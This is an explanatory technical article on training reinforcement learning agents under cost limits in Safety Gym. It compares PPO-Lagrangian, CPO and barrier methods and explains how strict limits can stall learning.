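# Safe exploration under cost limits in deep reinforcement learning: why strict limits can stall learning, and whether loosening and then tightening them helps

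## What does it mean to train an agent under a cost limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action served its task. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour actions that bring higher rewards. Some of the actions it tries do harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training, because it has learned nothing yet, and may hit people working nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent try enough actions to learn its task while limiting the harm it does in the process.

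Agents have mostly learned in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world for tasks that simulators model poorly, especially those that involve people. They proposed that the field standardise on counting unsafe events as a cost, separate from the reward, and limiting how much cost an agent may incur. A strict limit enforced from the first step can leave an agent unable to find any behaviour that does the task. One proposed remedy is to start with a loose limit, or none, and tighten it as the agent improves. How well this works depends a good deal on what the limit applies to and when.

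### A robot among hazards

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, to test such methods. In one of them, a small robot named Point moves about a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It earns reward for getting closer to its goal, a green circle, and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Hazards are scattered over the floor. They are circles that the robot can drive through, but each time step inside one adds 1 to its cost. The quickest way to a goal may well run through a hazard. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the next one starts with a new random layout, which stops the agent from memorising a route.

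The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here it is a neural network that takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs a probability distribution over movements, from which the agent randomly draws one. The robot explores through this randomness, which makes it act slightly differently in similar situations. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average total reward it collects in an episode.

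Policy-gradient algorithms improve the policy in rounds. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, uses only those episodes to estimate which small change to the network's weights would raise the return fastest, and makes that change. For Point, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps (thirty episodes) and 10 million steps in all.

Safety Gym's other environments vary the robot, the task and the number of unsafe elements. Besides Point, the robots are Car, which has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo, a four-legged robot that must also learn to walk. Besides Goal, the tasks are Button, in which the robot presses whichever button lights up, and Push, in which it pushes a box to a target. Unsafe elements include fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each pairing of robot and task comes in three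 levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, so 18 of the 27 environments have a cost. Many later tests use Safety Gymnasium, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes as the modern successor to Safety Gym.

### The limit as a formal problem

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one or more cost functions added, each with a limit of its own. With a single cost, the problem reads:

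maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C(π) is the total cost that policy π incurs in an episode, on average, and d is the cost limit. A policy that meets the condition is feasible. The best policy in a CMDP is the feasible one with the highest return, however much more an infeasible one might earn. (Achiam and colleagues discount later rewards and costs, so that they count for less. Ray and colleagues simply add them up, which makes d easier to read.)

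With a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and 1,000 steps to an episode, d limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in all of their constrained Safety Gym experiments, which lets Point spend an average of 25 steps per episode, or 2.5% of its time, inside hazards. At d = 0, Point may never enter a hazard, because costs cannot be negative and any chance of an unsafe step raises the average above zero. At d = ∞, or any d of at least 1,000, every policy is feasible and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, since no episode can cost more than 1,000.

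### What the limit applies to

A limit on average cost can still allow occasional episodes with very high cost. Suppose Point finishes 39 episodes without touching a hazard and stays inside one for the whole of the fortieth. Its average cost is 25, so its policy is feasible at d = 25. That might be acceptable if the cost represents wear on a gearbox, but it plainly would not be if the cost represents collisions with pedestrians.

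*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety limit. The table shows, in slightly simplified form, four that cover most cases. C is the total cost of one episode, c_t is the cost at step t, and δ is a small probability.

| Limit on | Condition | Meaning for Point |
|---|---|---|
| the average episode | average of C ≤ d | d unsafe steps per episode, averaged over many |
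| every episode | C ≤ d with probability 1 | no episode with more than d unsafe steps |
| the chance of any unsafe event | P(C > 0) ≤ δ | at most a share δ of episodes touch a hazard |
| every step | c_t ≤ d_t with probability 1, for all t | with d_t = 0, no contact at any moment |

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how much the damage in a single episode can differ from the average. An agent can keep choosing "left", which brings one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or choose "right", after which it receives neither. If every episode must stay within 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If the limit applies only to the average, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but by simple arithmetic, about one episode in six under the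 second policy brings no damage and about one in six brings ten units or more.

The kinds of limit are related but not interchangeable. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never greater than the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability with a stricter limit on the average. An average limit of 0.05, for example, keeps at least 95% of episodes free of unsafe steps. At d = 25 the inequality gives no information, because a probability can't exceed 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable choice of cost lets a cumulative limit imply a probabilistic one, but the two formulations are not equivalent. For Safety Gym's costs, an average of zero, a maximum of zero per episode and a maximum of zero per step all forbid any unsafe step,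 so the limits are the same at d = 0.

Per-step limits matter most where a single bad moment is the harm. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) count them among the most common requirements in practice, such as in driving and robot manipulation, and among the hardest to enforce. Most experiments on loosening and tightening a limit concern the average cost per episode, and their results don't automatically carry over to a rule such as "never hit a person".

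### When the limit applies

A designer also has to decide whether only the finished policy must obey the limit or whether every policy the agent runs while it learns must obey it too. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the second, much stronger requirement as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy used in that episode. They point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence and may break the limit before then.

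Meeting the stronger requirement takes prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume that the designer starts with a rough model of how the robot moves, a known bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by a margin under every model the bound allows. Without an assumption of this kind, they note, nobody can certify any policy as safe before trying it. Their guarantee covers only the average cost of each policy, so a particular episode can still exceed d. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) seeks a stronger guarantee and reports that its method, MASE, stayed within the limit in every episode of its Safety Gym experiments, while the methods it was compared with broke the limit in most of theirs.

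The limit d can mean either the training limit, which applies while the agent learns, or the deployment limit, which its finished policy must meet. Ray and colleagues kept both at 25. Annealing the limit means starting with a loose or infinite training limit and lowering it to the deployment limit. A designer can only do this if early violations are tolerable, either because they happen in a simulator or because the harm is small enough to accept for a while. If the deployment limit must hold from the first episode, annealing is ruled out, however efficient it might be.

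### Why a limit and not a penalty

The older way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. OpenAI illustrates the weakness of this method with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, the best policy is to drive recklessly and pay the fines. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training process adjusts the fine until the car stays within that rate.

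Ray and colleagues add that designers cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety, so they have to guess, train the agent, look at the result and guess again. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, but one that is too severe may keep it from learning anything. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*. Their robot must reach a target among obstacles, and low collision penalties lead it to move recklessly while high ones discourage it from exploring.

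The range of penalty coefficients that work can be narrow. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs cost whenever it leaves a safe region narrower than that circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to collect any reward.

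*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compared penalties for agents that had to gather data and then move to set end positions. Over 30 training runs per method, agents with a large fixed penalty for failure needed about 106 steps to finish, compared with 28 with no penalty and 18 with a penalty adjusted during training. The penalty was for leaving the task unfinished, not for danger, so the result is more relevant to how oversized penalties affect learning than to safety. *CSPO* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why designers end up with oversized penalties. A smooth penalty, such as one that grows with the square of the excess cost, typically matches the original limit exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. *CSPO* also explains that large coefficients make the gradient estimates noisier and the behaviour overly cautious.

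A cost limit also differs from a fixed penalty in having a point at which it is met. Safety requirements usually have such a point too, and Ray and colleagues observe that pushing the cost below it brings no useful gain in safety. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward would. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost must come from somewhere, but reply that designers can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a person should carry over from one task to the next better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

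There is a strong case for specifying safety requirements as cost limits, because a designer can say what 25 unsafe steps per episode means but can rarely say what a penalty coefficient of 5 means. The case that limits make learning itself work better is weaker, because the usual algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty.

### Two algorithms

PPO-Lagrangian extends PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm, by penalizing the agent for each unit of cost. The penalty per unit, a Lagrange multiplier written λ, rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so policies during training can exceed a limit that the final policy meets.

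Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps and is designed to satisfy the limit at each one. Its theory bounds how far a single step can exceed the limit, but the practical version relies on approximations, and Ray and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit in nearly all Safety Gym environments.

A penalty that adjusts during training can still be too high at times. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier of a Lagrangian method at 1,000 in their two Point environments, the agent stayed within the cost limit, but the high initial penalty could substantially reduce its return.

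### How to judge a training run

Ray and colleagues measure three things:

- **Final return** is J(π) for the policy at the end of training.
- **Final violation** is the amount by which that policy's average cost exceeds the limit, max(0, J_C(π) − d), and so is zero for a feasible policy.
- **Cost rate** is all the cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps.

The cost rate measures the harm done during training, unlike final return and final violation, which describe only the finished policy. With d = 25 and 1,000-step episodes, a run whose average episode just met the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. Over 10 million steps, that is still 250,000 unsafe steps.

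To compare results across environments, Ray and colleagues divide each measure by its value for PPO trained with no limit, so an agent with a normalised return of 1.0 collected as much reward as the unconstrained agent. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower return. Often neither ranks higher, because the agent with the higher return also has the higher cost rate.

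They concede that their choice of cost rate is open to dispute. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can dilute a bad start. This dilution matters especially for annealing. For example, if Point averages 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first tenth of training and 20 for the rest, its final policy is comfortably feasible at d = 25, with a final violation of zero, but its cost rate is 0.028, above the 0.025 that marks compliance on average. If training continued at 20 per episode until the run was twice as long, the rate would fall to 0.024, although the early harm would be the same.

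## How much return do agents lose under a strict limit?

Ray and colleagues made the first broad measurement when they introduced Safety Gym, training five algorithms on all 18 environments that have a cost. Two algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignored cost. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) is related to PPO and caps how far the policy can move in one update. The other three, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, had to keep to a cost limit of d = 25. The researchers ran each algorithm three times per environment, with different random seeds. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million.

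The table gives each algorithm's final return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. The number in brackets is the algorithm's cost above the limit, as a fraction of PPO's cost above the limit.

| Algorithm | All 18 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 (0.03) | 0.354 (0.03) | 0.126 (0.02) | 0.348 (0.05) | 0.373 (0.00) | 0.000 (0.02) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 (0.02) | 0.509 (0.02) | 0.153 (0.01) | 0.565 (0.01) | 0.374 (0.02) | 0.054 (0.02) |
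| CPO | 0.784 (0.59) | 0.946 (0.76) | 0.621 (0.43) | 1.005 (0.35) | 0.794 (0.36) | 0.552 (1.07) |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 (1.13) | 1.127 (1.23) | 1.061 (1.04) | 1.436 (0.98) | 1.158 (0.91) | 0.688 (1.51) |

PPO-Lagrangian roughly kept to the limit and collected 24% of the return that PPO collected without a limit. It did much worse on level 2 than on level 1. Unconstrained agents incur far higher costs on level 2, so the same limit of d = 25 requires a much larger cut in cost.

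PPO-Lagrangian earned no return on Doggo, which lowers its overall average considerably. On Point and Car alone, it averages about 0.36. Ray and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning did teach Doggo to walk, and that constrained algorithms made progress with robots that don't need to walk. But the algorithms they tried could not learn to walk and satisfy the constraints at the same time.

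CPO earned a much higher return, 0.784, but its excess cost was 59% of PPO's, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods under the benchmark's rule. On Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which was trained without one.

These 2019 scores come from three seeds and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues caution against reading them as the best each type of algorithm can do.

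### What the scores leave open

A score of 0.24 does not mean that safety costs three quarters of the return. Unconstrained PPO earns part of its return by driving through hazards, and a feasible policy can do little of that. Even a perfect constrained algorithm might therefore score below 1. Let R_PPO be the return of unconstrained PPO, R_A the return of a feasible agent trained by some algorithm A, and R*(d) the highest return that any feasible policy can earn at limit d. Then:

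R_PPO − R_A = [R_PPO − R*(d)] + [R*(d) − R_A]

The difference R_PPO − R*(d) is the return that any algorithm must give up to meet the limit d. The difference R*(d) − R_A is the further return this agent loses because it failed to learn a better policy that also meets the limit. Safety Gym's scores measure only the sum of these two losses.

Agents without a limit can earn more than PPO. TRPO earned 44% more on the Point environments, where CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost. If the baseline is a mediocre agent, the measured loss of return from a limit could be zero in some environments, or even negative.

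Separating the two parts requires R*(d), which nobody knows for Safety Gym. But the return of any known feasible policy is a lower bound on it. If two runs end at the same cost and one earns less return, the difference between them is due to failure to learn, whatever the value of R*(d).

The 2019 results already contain such a pair. On Point, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.348, both close to the limit and at almost the same cost rate. PPO-Lagrangian lost 0.652 relative to PPO, and at least 0.217 of that, a third, was return that a feasible policy could have earned. However, that third may come from PPO being a weaker learner rather than from the limit. TRPO also beat PPO without a limit, and each algorithm kept a similar share of its unconstrained return when the limit applied, roughly 39% for TRPO and 35% for PPO.

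Randomly mixing two policies gives another lower bound on the return to expect. Because the limit d applies to the average cost per episode, a designer could choose at random before each episode between an unsafe policy and one that stands still. Suppose the unsafe policy has return R and cost C, with C above d, and the idle one has zero return and zero cost. Running the unsafe policy with probability d/C meets the limit exactly and gives an average return of R × d/C. This method is unsuitable where a single bad episode is serious, but its return is still a fair minimum to expect of an agent that only has to meet the limit on average.

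### Standings in 2026

*CSPO* compares 12 algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all at a cost limit of d = 25, with 10 million steps and five seeds each. Four are Safety Gym-style navigation tasks. In the other five, simulated bodies such as Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid earn reward for moving forwards and incur cost for moving too fast. The paper's own algorithm, also called CSPO, is PPO-Lagrangian with a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit.

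The comparison has no agent trained without a limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for such agents on some of the same tasks, after 1 million steps of training with either PPO or MPO (which reuses stored experience). The paper also lists the best result after 10 million steps from SafePO, a collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The next table combines the two papers' figures for three tasks, with final cost in brackets.

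| Task | PPO, no limit (1M steps) | MPO, no limit (1M) | Best of SafePO (10M) | PPO-Lagrangian (10M) | CSPO (10M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.2 (51) | 28.0 (57) | 19.0 (23) | 21.8 (22) | 23.8 (24) |
| CarButton | 16.8 (333) | 26.0 (250) | 0.1 (12) | 0.5 (26) | 0.7 (23) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,671 (151) | 8,654 (979) | 3,337 (1) | 1,841 (25) | 2,008 (16) |

The comparison is rough because the constrained agents trained for ten times as many steps as the unconstrained ones, which makes them look better, and the two groups were trained with different code. But the results differ so much across the three tasks that the pattern is still clear.

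On PointGoal, a cost limit of 25 now takes little return away from a well-trained agent, whatever the exact maximum is. CSPO earned 94% of unconstrained PPO's return and 85% of MPO's, at less than half their cost. That is almost twice the return of about 12 that the coin toss would earn with MPO as the unsafe policy.

PPO-Lagrangian's return of 21.8 is within 10% of CSPO's, though, and its results varied enough between seeds that the two ranges overlap. On CarGoal, its return was slightly higher than CSPO's (27.7 against 27.1), but it slightly exceeded the limit. The same basic method averaged 0.348 on Point in 2019, but that average covers six environments, three of them densely packed with unsafe elements, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer figures. Still, better settings and code may have contributed as much to progress on the easier tasks as new algorithms have.

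In HalfCheetah, by contrast, agents clearly lose a lot of return by staying within the limit. The agent earns reward by running and incurs cost by running too fast, so the limit rules out much of the behavior that the reward encourages. Unconstrained MPO earned 8,654 with an average cost of 979. *CSPO* reports that three quite different algorithms finished within the limit with returns between 2,749 and 2,871, and the best SafePO result is 3,337. Because such different methods earned similar returns, all far below the unconstrained agent's, the limit is a more likely cause of the loss than poor learning.

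CSPO's return on HalfCheetah was only 2,008. CSPO also trailed the best SafePO result on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, but by less than 2% on each. This comparison favors SafePO, because it uses the best SafePO algorithm for each task. CSPO's clearest gains were in navigation, where it had the highest return of any feasible agent on all four tasks.

In CarButton, the winning return was 0.7. A few agents earned up to 1.1, but their costs were 33 or higher, above the limit of d = 25. Without a limit, PPO and MPO earned 16.8 and 26.0, at ten or more times the permitted cost. One possible explanation is that pressing buttons among moving obstacles is dangerous, so little return is possible within the limit.

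This can't be the whole explanation, because randomly alternating between MPO and standing still would do better. Running MPO in one episode out of ten and standing still in the other nine would earn about 2.6 at an average cost of 25, nearly four times what CSPO earned. A policy with zero return and zero cost does exist on this task, since one of the agents that Milosevic and colleagues trained finished with exactly that. Even if MPO's cost is at the top of its reported range, the mixture's return only falls to about 2.2. Every feasible agent in these comparisons earned less than this on CarButton, and at least that shortfall comes from failure to learn. No published result establishes how much of the remaining gap to 26 is due to the cost limit itself.

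Neither paper tested Doggo, so the worst scores of 2019 have no counterpart in these standings.

### Limits near zero

The most direct way to measure how much return agents lose under stricter limits would be to train one good algorithm at many limits and plot return against the limit d. The best achievable return, R*(d), can never rise as the limit tightens, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The curve is also concave, because a designer can mix policies by coin toss. Each further cut in the limit therefore reduces the best return by at least as much as the last cut of the same size, so the final cuts towards zero should lose the most return per unit of cost avoided.

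*CSPO* tests several cost limits on PointGoal. It reports that return grew steadily during training and that the agent recovered quickly from violations as the limit became stricter, but it does not quantify the return lost at each limit.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym with limits of 0.5, 0, −0.1 and −1.0. Both algorithms brought their average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but with a limit of 0, neither reached zero violations even after training had converged, because their costs kept oscillating around the limit.

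He and colleagues also tested negative limits, which are impossible to satisfy because costs can't fall below zero, as a way to build in a safety margin. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but with what they call "significant performance drops". They attribute the drops to CPO ignoring reward and updating only to reduce cost when no feasible policy is in reach. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of zero, which they attribute to the penalty staying roughly the same. That explanation is not quite satisfying, because cost is always above a limit of −1.0, so the multiplier ought to keep rising.

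They then kept the limit unchanged and changed the cost. One version assigned a cost to every step that took the agent closer to the nearest hazard, whether or not it touched one. CPO quickly reached zero violations under this rule but again lost return, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero with a satisfactory return. Finally, they used an evolutionary search to find an extra cost to add to the original. The search started from 50 random candidates and scored each by the violations that remained after both algorithms trained with it. Agents trained with the best candidate finished with zero violations in every environment tested and returns comparable to those of the same algorithms without it.

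That last result suggests that most of CPO's drop at −1.0 was not necessary for reaching zero violations, because agents with a better-designed cost reached zero without a comparable loss. It is not evidence for safe exploration, though, because the zero refers only to violations by the finished policies. Each round of the search involved training a hundred agents, all of which explored by trial and error.

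Milosevic and colleagues bear on very small limits only indirectly, since they kept d at 25 in all their Safety-Gymnasium experiments. Their method does not count costs towards a total. Each unsafe step instead reduces the weight of the current reward and of everything that follows, as though the episode might have ended there. On three of the four tasks that penalise speed, one of their two algorithms, AS-SAC, finished so far below 25 that its policies would also meet a limit of 0.5:

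- on Ant, it earned 2,779 at a cost of 0.4
- on HalfCheetah, it earned 2,608 at a cost of 0.2
- on Humanoid, it earned 5,549 at a cost of 0.0.

These returns are 78% to 84% of the best SafePO results, reached with a tenth of the training. On these three tasks, an agent that already mostly keeps to the speed limit seems to lose little return by going from a few violations to almost none, probably because it can hold its speed just under the threshold.

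On two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarButton, agents lost nearly all their return when the algorithm penalized unsafe steps more heavily. Milosevic and colleagues trained AS-SAC with five fixed penalty strengths, from 0.005 to 0.5. This changes the penalty for an unsafe step, not the limit itself, but it is the closest they come to testing strictness. On PointGoal, the agent's return at 0.005 was 26.9 with a cost of 46, close to an unconstrained agent. At 0.05 and above, its return was zero. On CarButton, return fell from 11.3 at the weakest setting to about zero at all the others. On HalfCheetah, return declined only from 2,918 to 2,766 as the strength rose from 0.05 to 0.5.

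They describe this as a "phase transition" between policies that satisfy the constraint but earn almost no reward and policies that earn a high reward by ignoring it. But in six of the eight results at the four stronger penalty settings on the two navigation tasks, the penalty left agents with a return near zero and a cost still above the limit.

In PointGoal, the AS-SAC agent trained with the strength fixed at 0.05 lost almost all of its return because it failed to learn. It finished with a return of −0.3 at a cost of 22.9. When the strength rose gradually and training lasted 3 million steps instead of 1 million, AS-SAC reached a return of 18.1 at a cost of 23.3. CSPO's agent earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7 after 10 million steps. Longer training probably explains some of the improvement, but all three agents finished at nearly the same cost, so staying safe reduced their returns by nearly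 the same amount.

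## Why can a strict limit stop an agent from learning?

The way an algorithm turns a cost limit into changes to the policy's weights can cause failures to learn like the AS-SAC agent's on PointGoal. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and barrier methods each do this differently, but all of them can push an agent away from behaviour it still needs to practise.

All three rules use an estimate called the advantage. The reward advantage of an action, A, is the reward the agent can expect after that action minus the reward it can expect on average from its policy in the same situation. The cost advantage, A_C, is the same difference for cost, so an action with a positive A_C is more dangerous than usual.

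### A price that rises faster than skill

PPO-Lagrangian looks for the policy with the highest J(π) − λJ_C(π), where λ is the price of one unit of cost. It scores each action by A − λA_C, and PPO then makes the high-scoring actions more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a small step size. The maximum keeps the penalty weight from going negative, since a negative weight would reward the agent for unsafe behaviour.

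An invented example shows how this rule can go wrong. Let d = 25 and η = 0.001, and suppose Point can end up with one of three policies. It can stand still, for a return of 0 and a cost of 0, drive clumsily, as it might early in training, for a return of 2 and a cost of 60, or drive skilfully, for a return of 20 and a cost of 20. Training starts at λ = 0, so clumsy driving scores 2 and standing still scores 0. But the cost of clumsy driving is 35 above the limit, so a single update raises λ to 0.001 × 35 = 0.035.

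| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.035 | Score at λ = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy driving | 2 | 60 | 2 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Skilled driving | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19.3 | 19.8 |

Under the new penalty, standing still scores 0 and clumsy driving scores −0.1. Skilled driving would score 19.3, but PPO learns only from episodes that the current policy produces, and Point has never driven skilfully.

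Standing still beats a policy once λ exceeds that policy's return divided by its cost. This ratio is 2/60, or about 0.033, for clumsy driving and 1 for skilled driving. Beginners get little return and collide often, so a λ that would barely affect an expert is enough to make them stop.

At d = 25, the stall can be temporary. While Point stands still, its cost is 25 below the limit, so each update lowers λ by 0.025. One update brings λ down to 0.010, where clumsy driving scores 1.4 and is again better than standing still. At d = 0, λ can never fall, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Standing still leaves λ unchanged, since 0.001 × (0 − 0) = 0, and every hazard the robot touches raises it for the rest of training.

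For limits in between, the strictness of the limit determines how much practice the agent gets. Suppose that Point never improves and always follows whichever of standing still and clumsy driving has the higher score. The training schedule that Ray and colleagues used for Point allows 333 updates. Working through the rule by hand gives these figures:

| Limit d | Rise in λ after a round of clumsy driving | Fall in λ after a round of standing still | Rounds of driving out of 333 |
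|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 139 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 1 |

Over a long run with d above zero, the rises and falls must balance, so the average cost settles at d. Point therefore drives in d/60 of all rounds. Tightening the limit from 25 to 1 cuts its practice by a factor of about 20.

Real agents change gradually and get better as they practise, so the example overstates the problem. If Point improved only slightly, to a return of 4 at a cost of 50, it would keep driving until λ reached 0.08. Whether it learns depends on whether its return per unit of cost rises fast enough to stay above λ. Even a limit of zero doesn't always stop an agent from moving. The PPO-Lagrangian agents that He and colleagues trained at d = 0 still had violations after training converged, so they were evidently still moving.

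An agent that has stalled in this way may still appear to be moving. Over many rounds at d = 25, the Point of the example averages a return of 0.83 and a cost of 25. *CSPO* reports a similar result for PPO-Lagrangian on CarButton, with a return of 0.5 and a cost of 26. The similarity doesn't prove that the cause is the same. But when an agent only knows how to drive badly, the rule leads it to use up its whole cost allowance and get almost no return.

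Results also depend on the multiplier's starting value and its step size, η. In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) compared a Lagrangian method with CPO and their own barrier method, running each experiment ten times. On Point-Circle, a version of the circle task that Achiam and colleagues used, the Lagrangian method performed worst. They attribute this to a poorly chosen starting multiplier and step size (0.01 for both). On HalfCheetah-Safe, which has a speed limit, it finished below the cost limit but had the lowest return of any method. They had searched a grid for good settings, but they were also arguing for a rival method.

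### Steps that ignore reward

CPO has no multiplier that carries over from one batch to the next. At each update it looks for the policy π with the highest average reward advantage that meets two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + average of A_C / (1 − γ) ≤ d

KL(π, π_k) ≤ ε

π_k is the current policy. The first condition is called the surrogate constraint, because it uses an estimate in place of the new policy's true cost, which CPO can't measure without running that policy. The estimate takes the current policy's cost and adds the predicted change. Dividing by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, turns a change per step into a change in the discounted total.

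The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimate to be reliable. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the agent meets. ε is a small number the designer chooses.

CPO does penalize cost when it solves this problem, but it calculates the penalty's weight from scratch at each update. If Point goes back to standing still at d = 25, CPO can set that weight to zero at the next update. At d = 0, standing still leaves no slack, so CPO can only take steps that it predicts will add no cost.

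The trouble starts when the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region meets it. Let c be the excess, J_C(π_k) − d. Let b be the gradient of cost, which shows how cost changes with each of the network's weights, and let H be the matrix that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights change. To a first approximation, the largest cut in cost that CPO can make in one step is √(2ε bᵀH⁻¹b). If c is larger than this, no permitted step reaches the limit. Achiam and colleagues then use a recovery step:

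θ_{k+1} = θ_k − √(2ε / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

θ stands for the network's weights. Reward does not appear anywhere in this formula. The step moves the policy in whichever direction lowers cost fastest, as far as the trust region allows, and a further check may then shorten it.

In the clumsy driving example, the cost is 60 and the limit is 25. If one step can cut cost by at most 5, CPO needs seven updates in a row to reach the limit, and cost alone determines all seven. (On the seventh, only one permitted step reaches the limit, and it is the same as the recovery step.) With a limit of d = 0, CPO needs twelve updates.

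Whether the agent keeps its skill in the meantime depends on how it lowers its cost. Point can touch fewer hazards by steering round them, which preserves its ability to reach goals, or by slowing down everywhere, which doesn't. A recovery step favours whichever change cuts cost faster. For a robot that can't yet steer, that is probably slowing down, and the agent would then lose what little it has learned about its task.

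This design is still in use. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) controls the risk of very costly episodes as well as average cost. If the lowest average cost within reach is still above the limit, it replaces the ordinary update with a step that only reduces average cost. In the extreme case, no policy can meet the limit, and He and colleagues give this as the reason CPO loses return at a limit of −1.0.

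An agent is more likely to start outside a stricter limit. In Point-Gather, a robot collects apples and must avoid bombs. Liu and colleagues report that a randomly initialised policy picks up about 0.8 bombs per episode. At a limit of 1, training therefore starts from a feasible policy, and CPO earned almost the same reward as TRPO did without a limit. At the usual limit of 0.1, the starting policy has eight times the permitted cost. CPO reduced its cost to the limit, but Liu and colleagues observed that it then stopped improving, and it ended with less reward than their barrier method. This is consistent with early recovery steps reducing the agent's return, although their curves can't separate the effect of those steps from other differences between the two algorithms.

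On harder tasks, CPO tends to fail in the opposite way. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, found that CPO and related algorithms usually get nearly as much reward as unconstrained agents but sacrifice safety to do so, especially with complex robots. Ray and colleagues' results for CPO on Safety Gym show the same pattern. The recovery step can make an agent overcautious, but there is little sign that this usually happens to CPO agents.

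### Barriers that need a feasible start

A barrier method adds a term to the objective that drops steeply as cost approaches the limit. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), uses PPO's estimate of return and in effect maximises:

J(π) + log(d − J_C(π)) / t

The designer chooses t, which must be positive. A larger t makes the barrier weaker everywhere except very close to the limit.

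In the gradient of this formula, the barrier also gives cost a weight, equal to 1 / (t(d − J_C)). With d = 25 and t = 20, the weight is 0.002 for a policy that stands still and has no cost, 0.01 for one with a cost of 20 and 0.5 for one with a cost of 24.9. Because the weight depends only on the current policy's cost, an accident early in training doesn't raise it permanently. Liu and colleagues prove that with a single limit, the barrier lowers the best achievable value of the objective by at most 1/t if the best policy lies strictly inside the limit. They also found that a larger t leads to higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence.

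Within the limit, the barrier penalizes an inexperienced agent only slightly. An agent that drives with a return of 2 and a cost of 24 scores 2 + log(1)/20, which is 2. Standing still scores log(25)/20, or about 0.16, so the agent gains more by driving.

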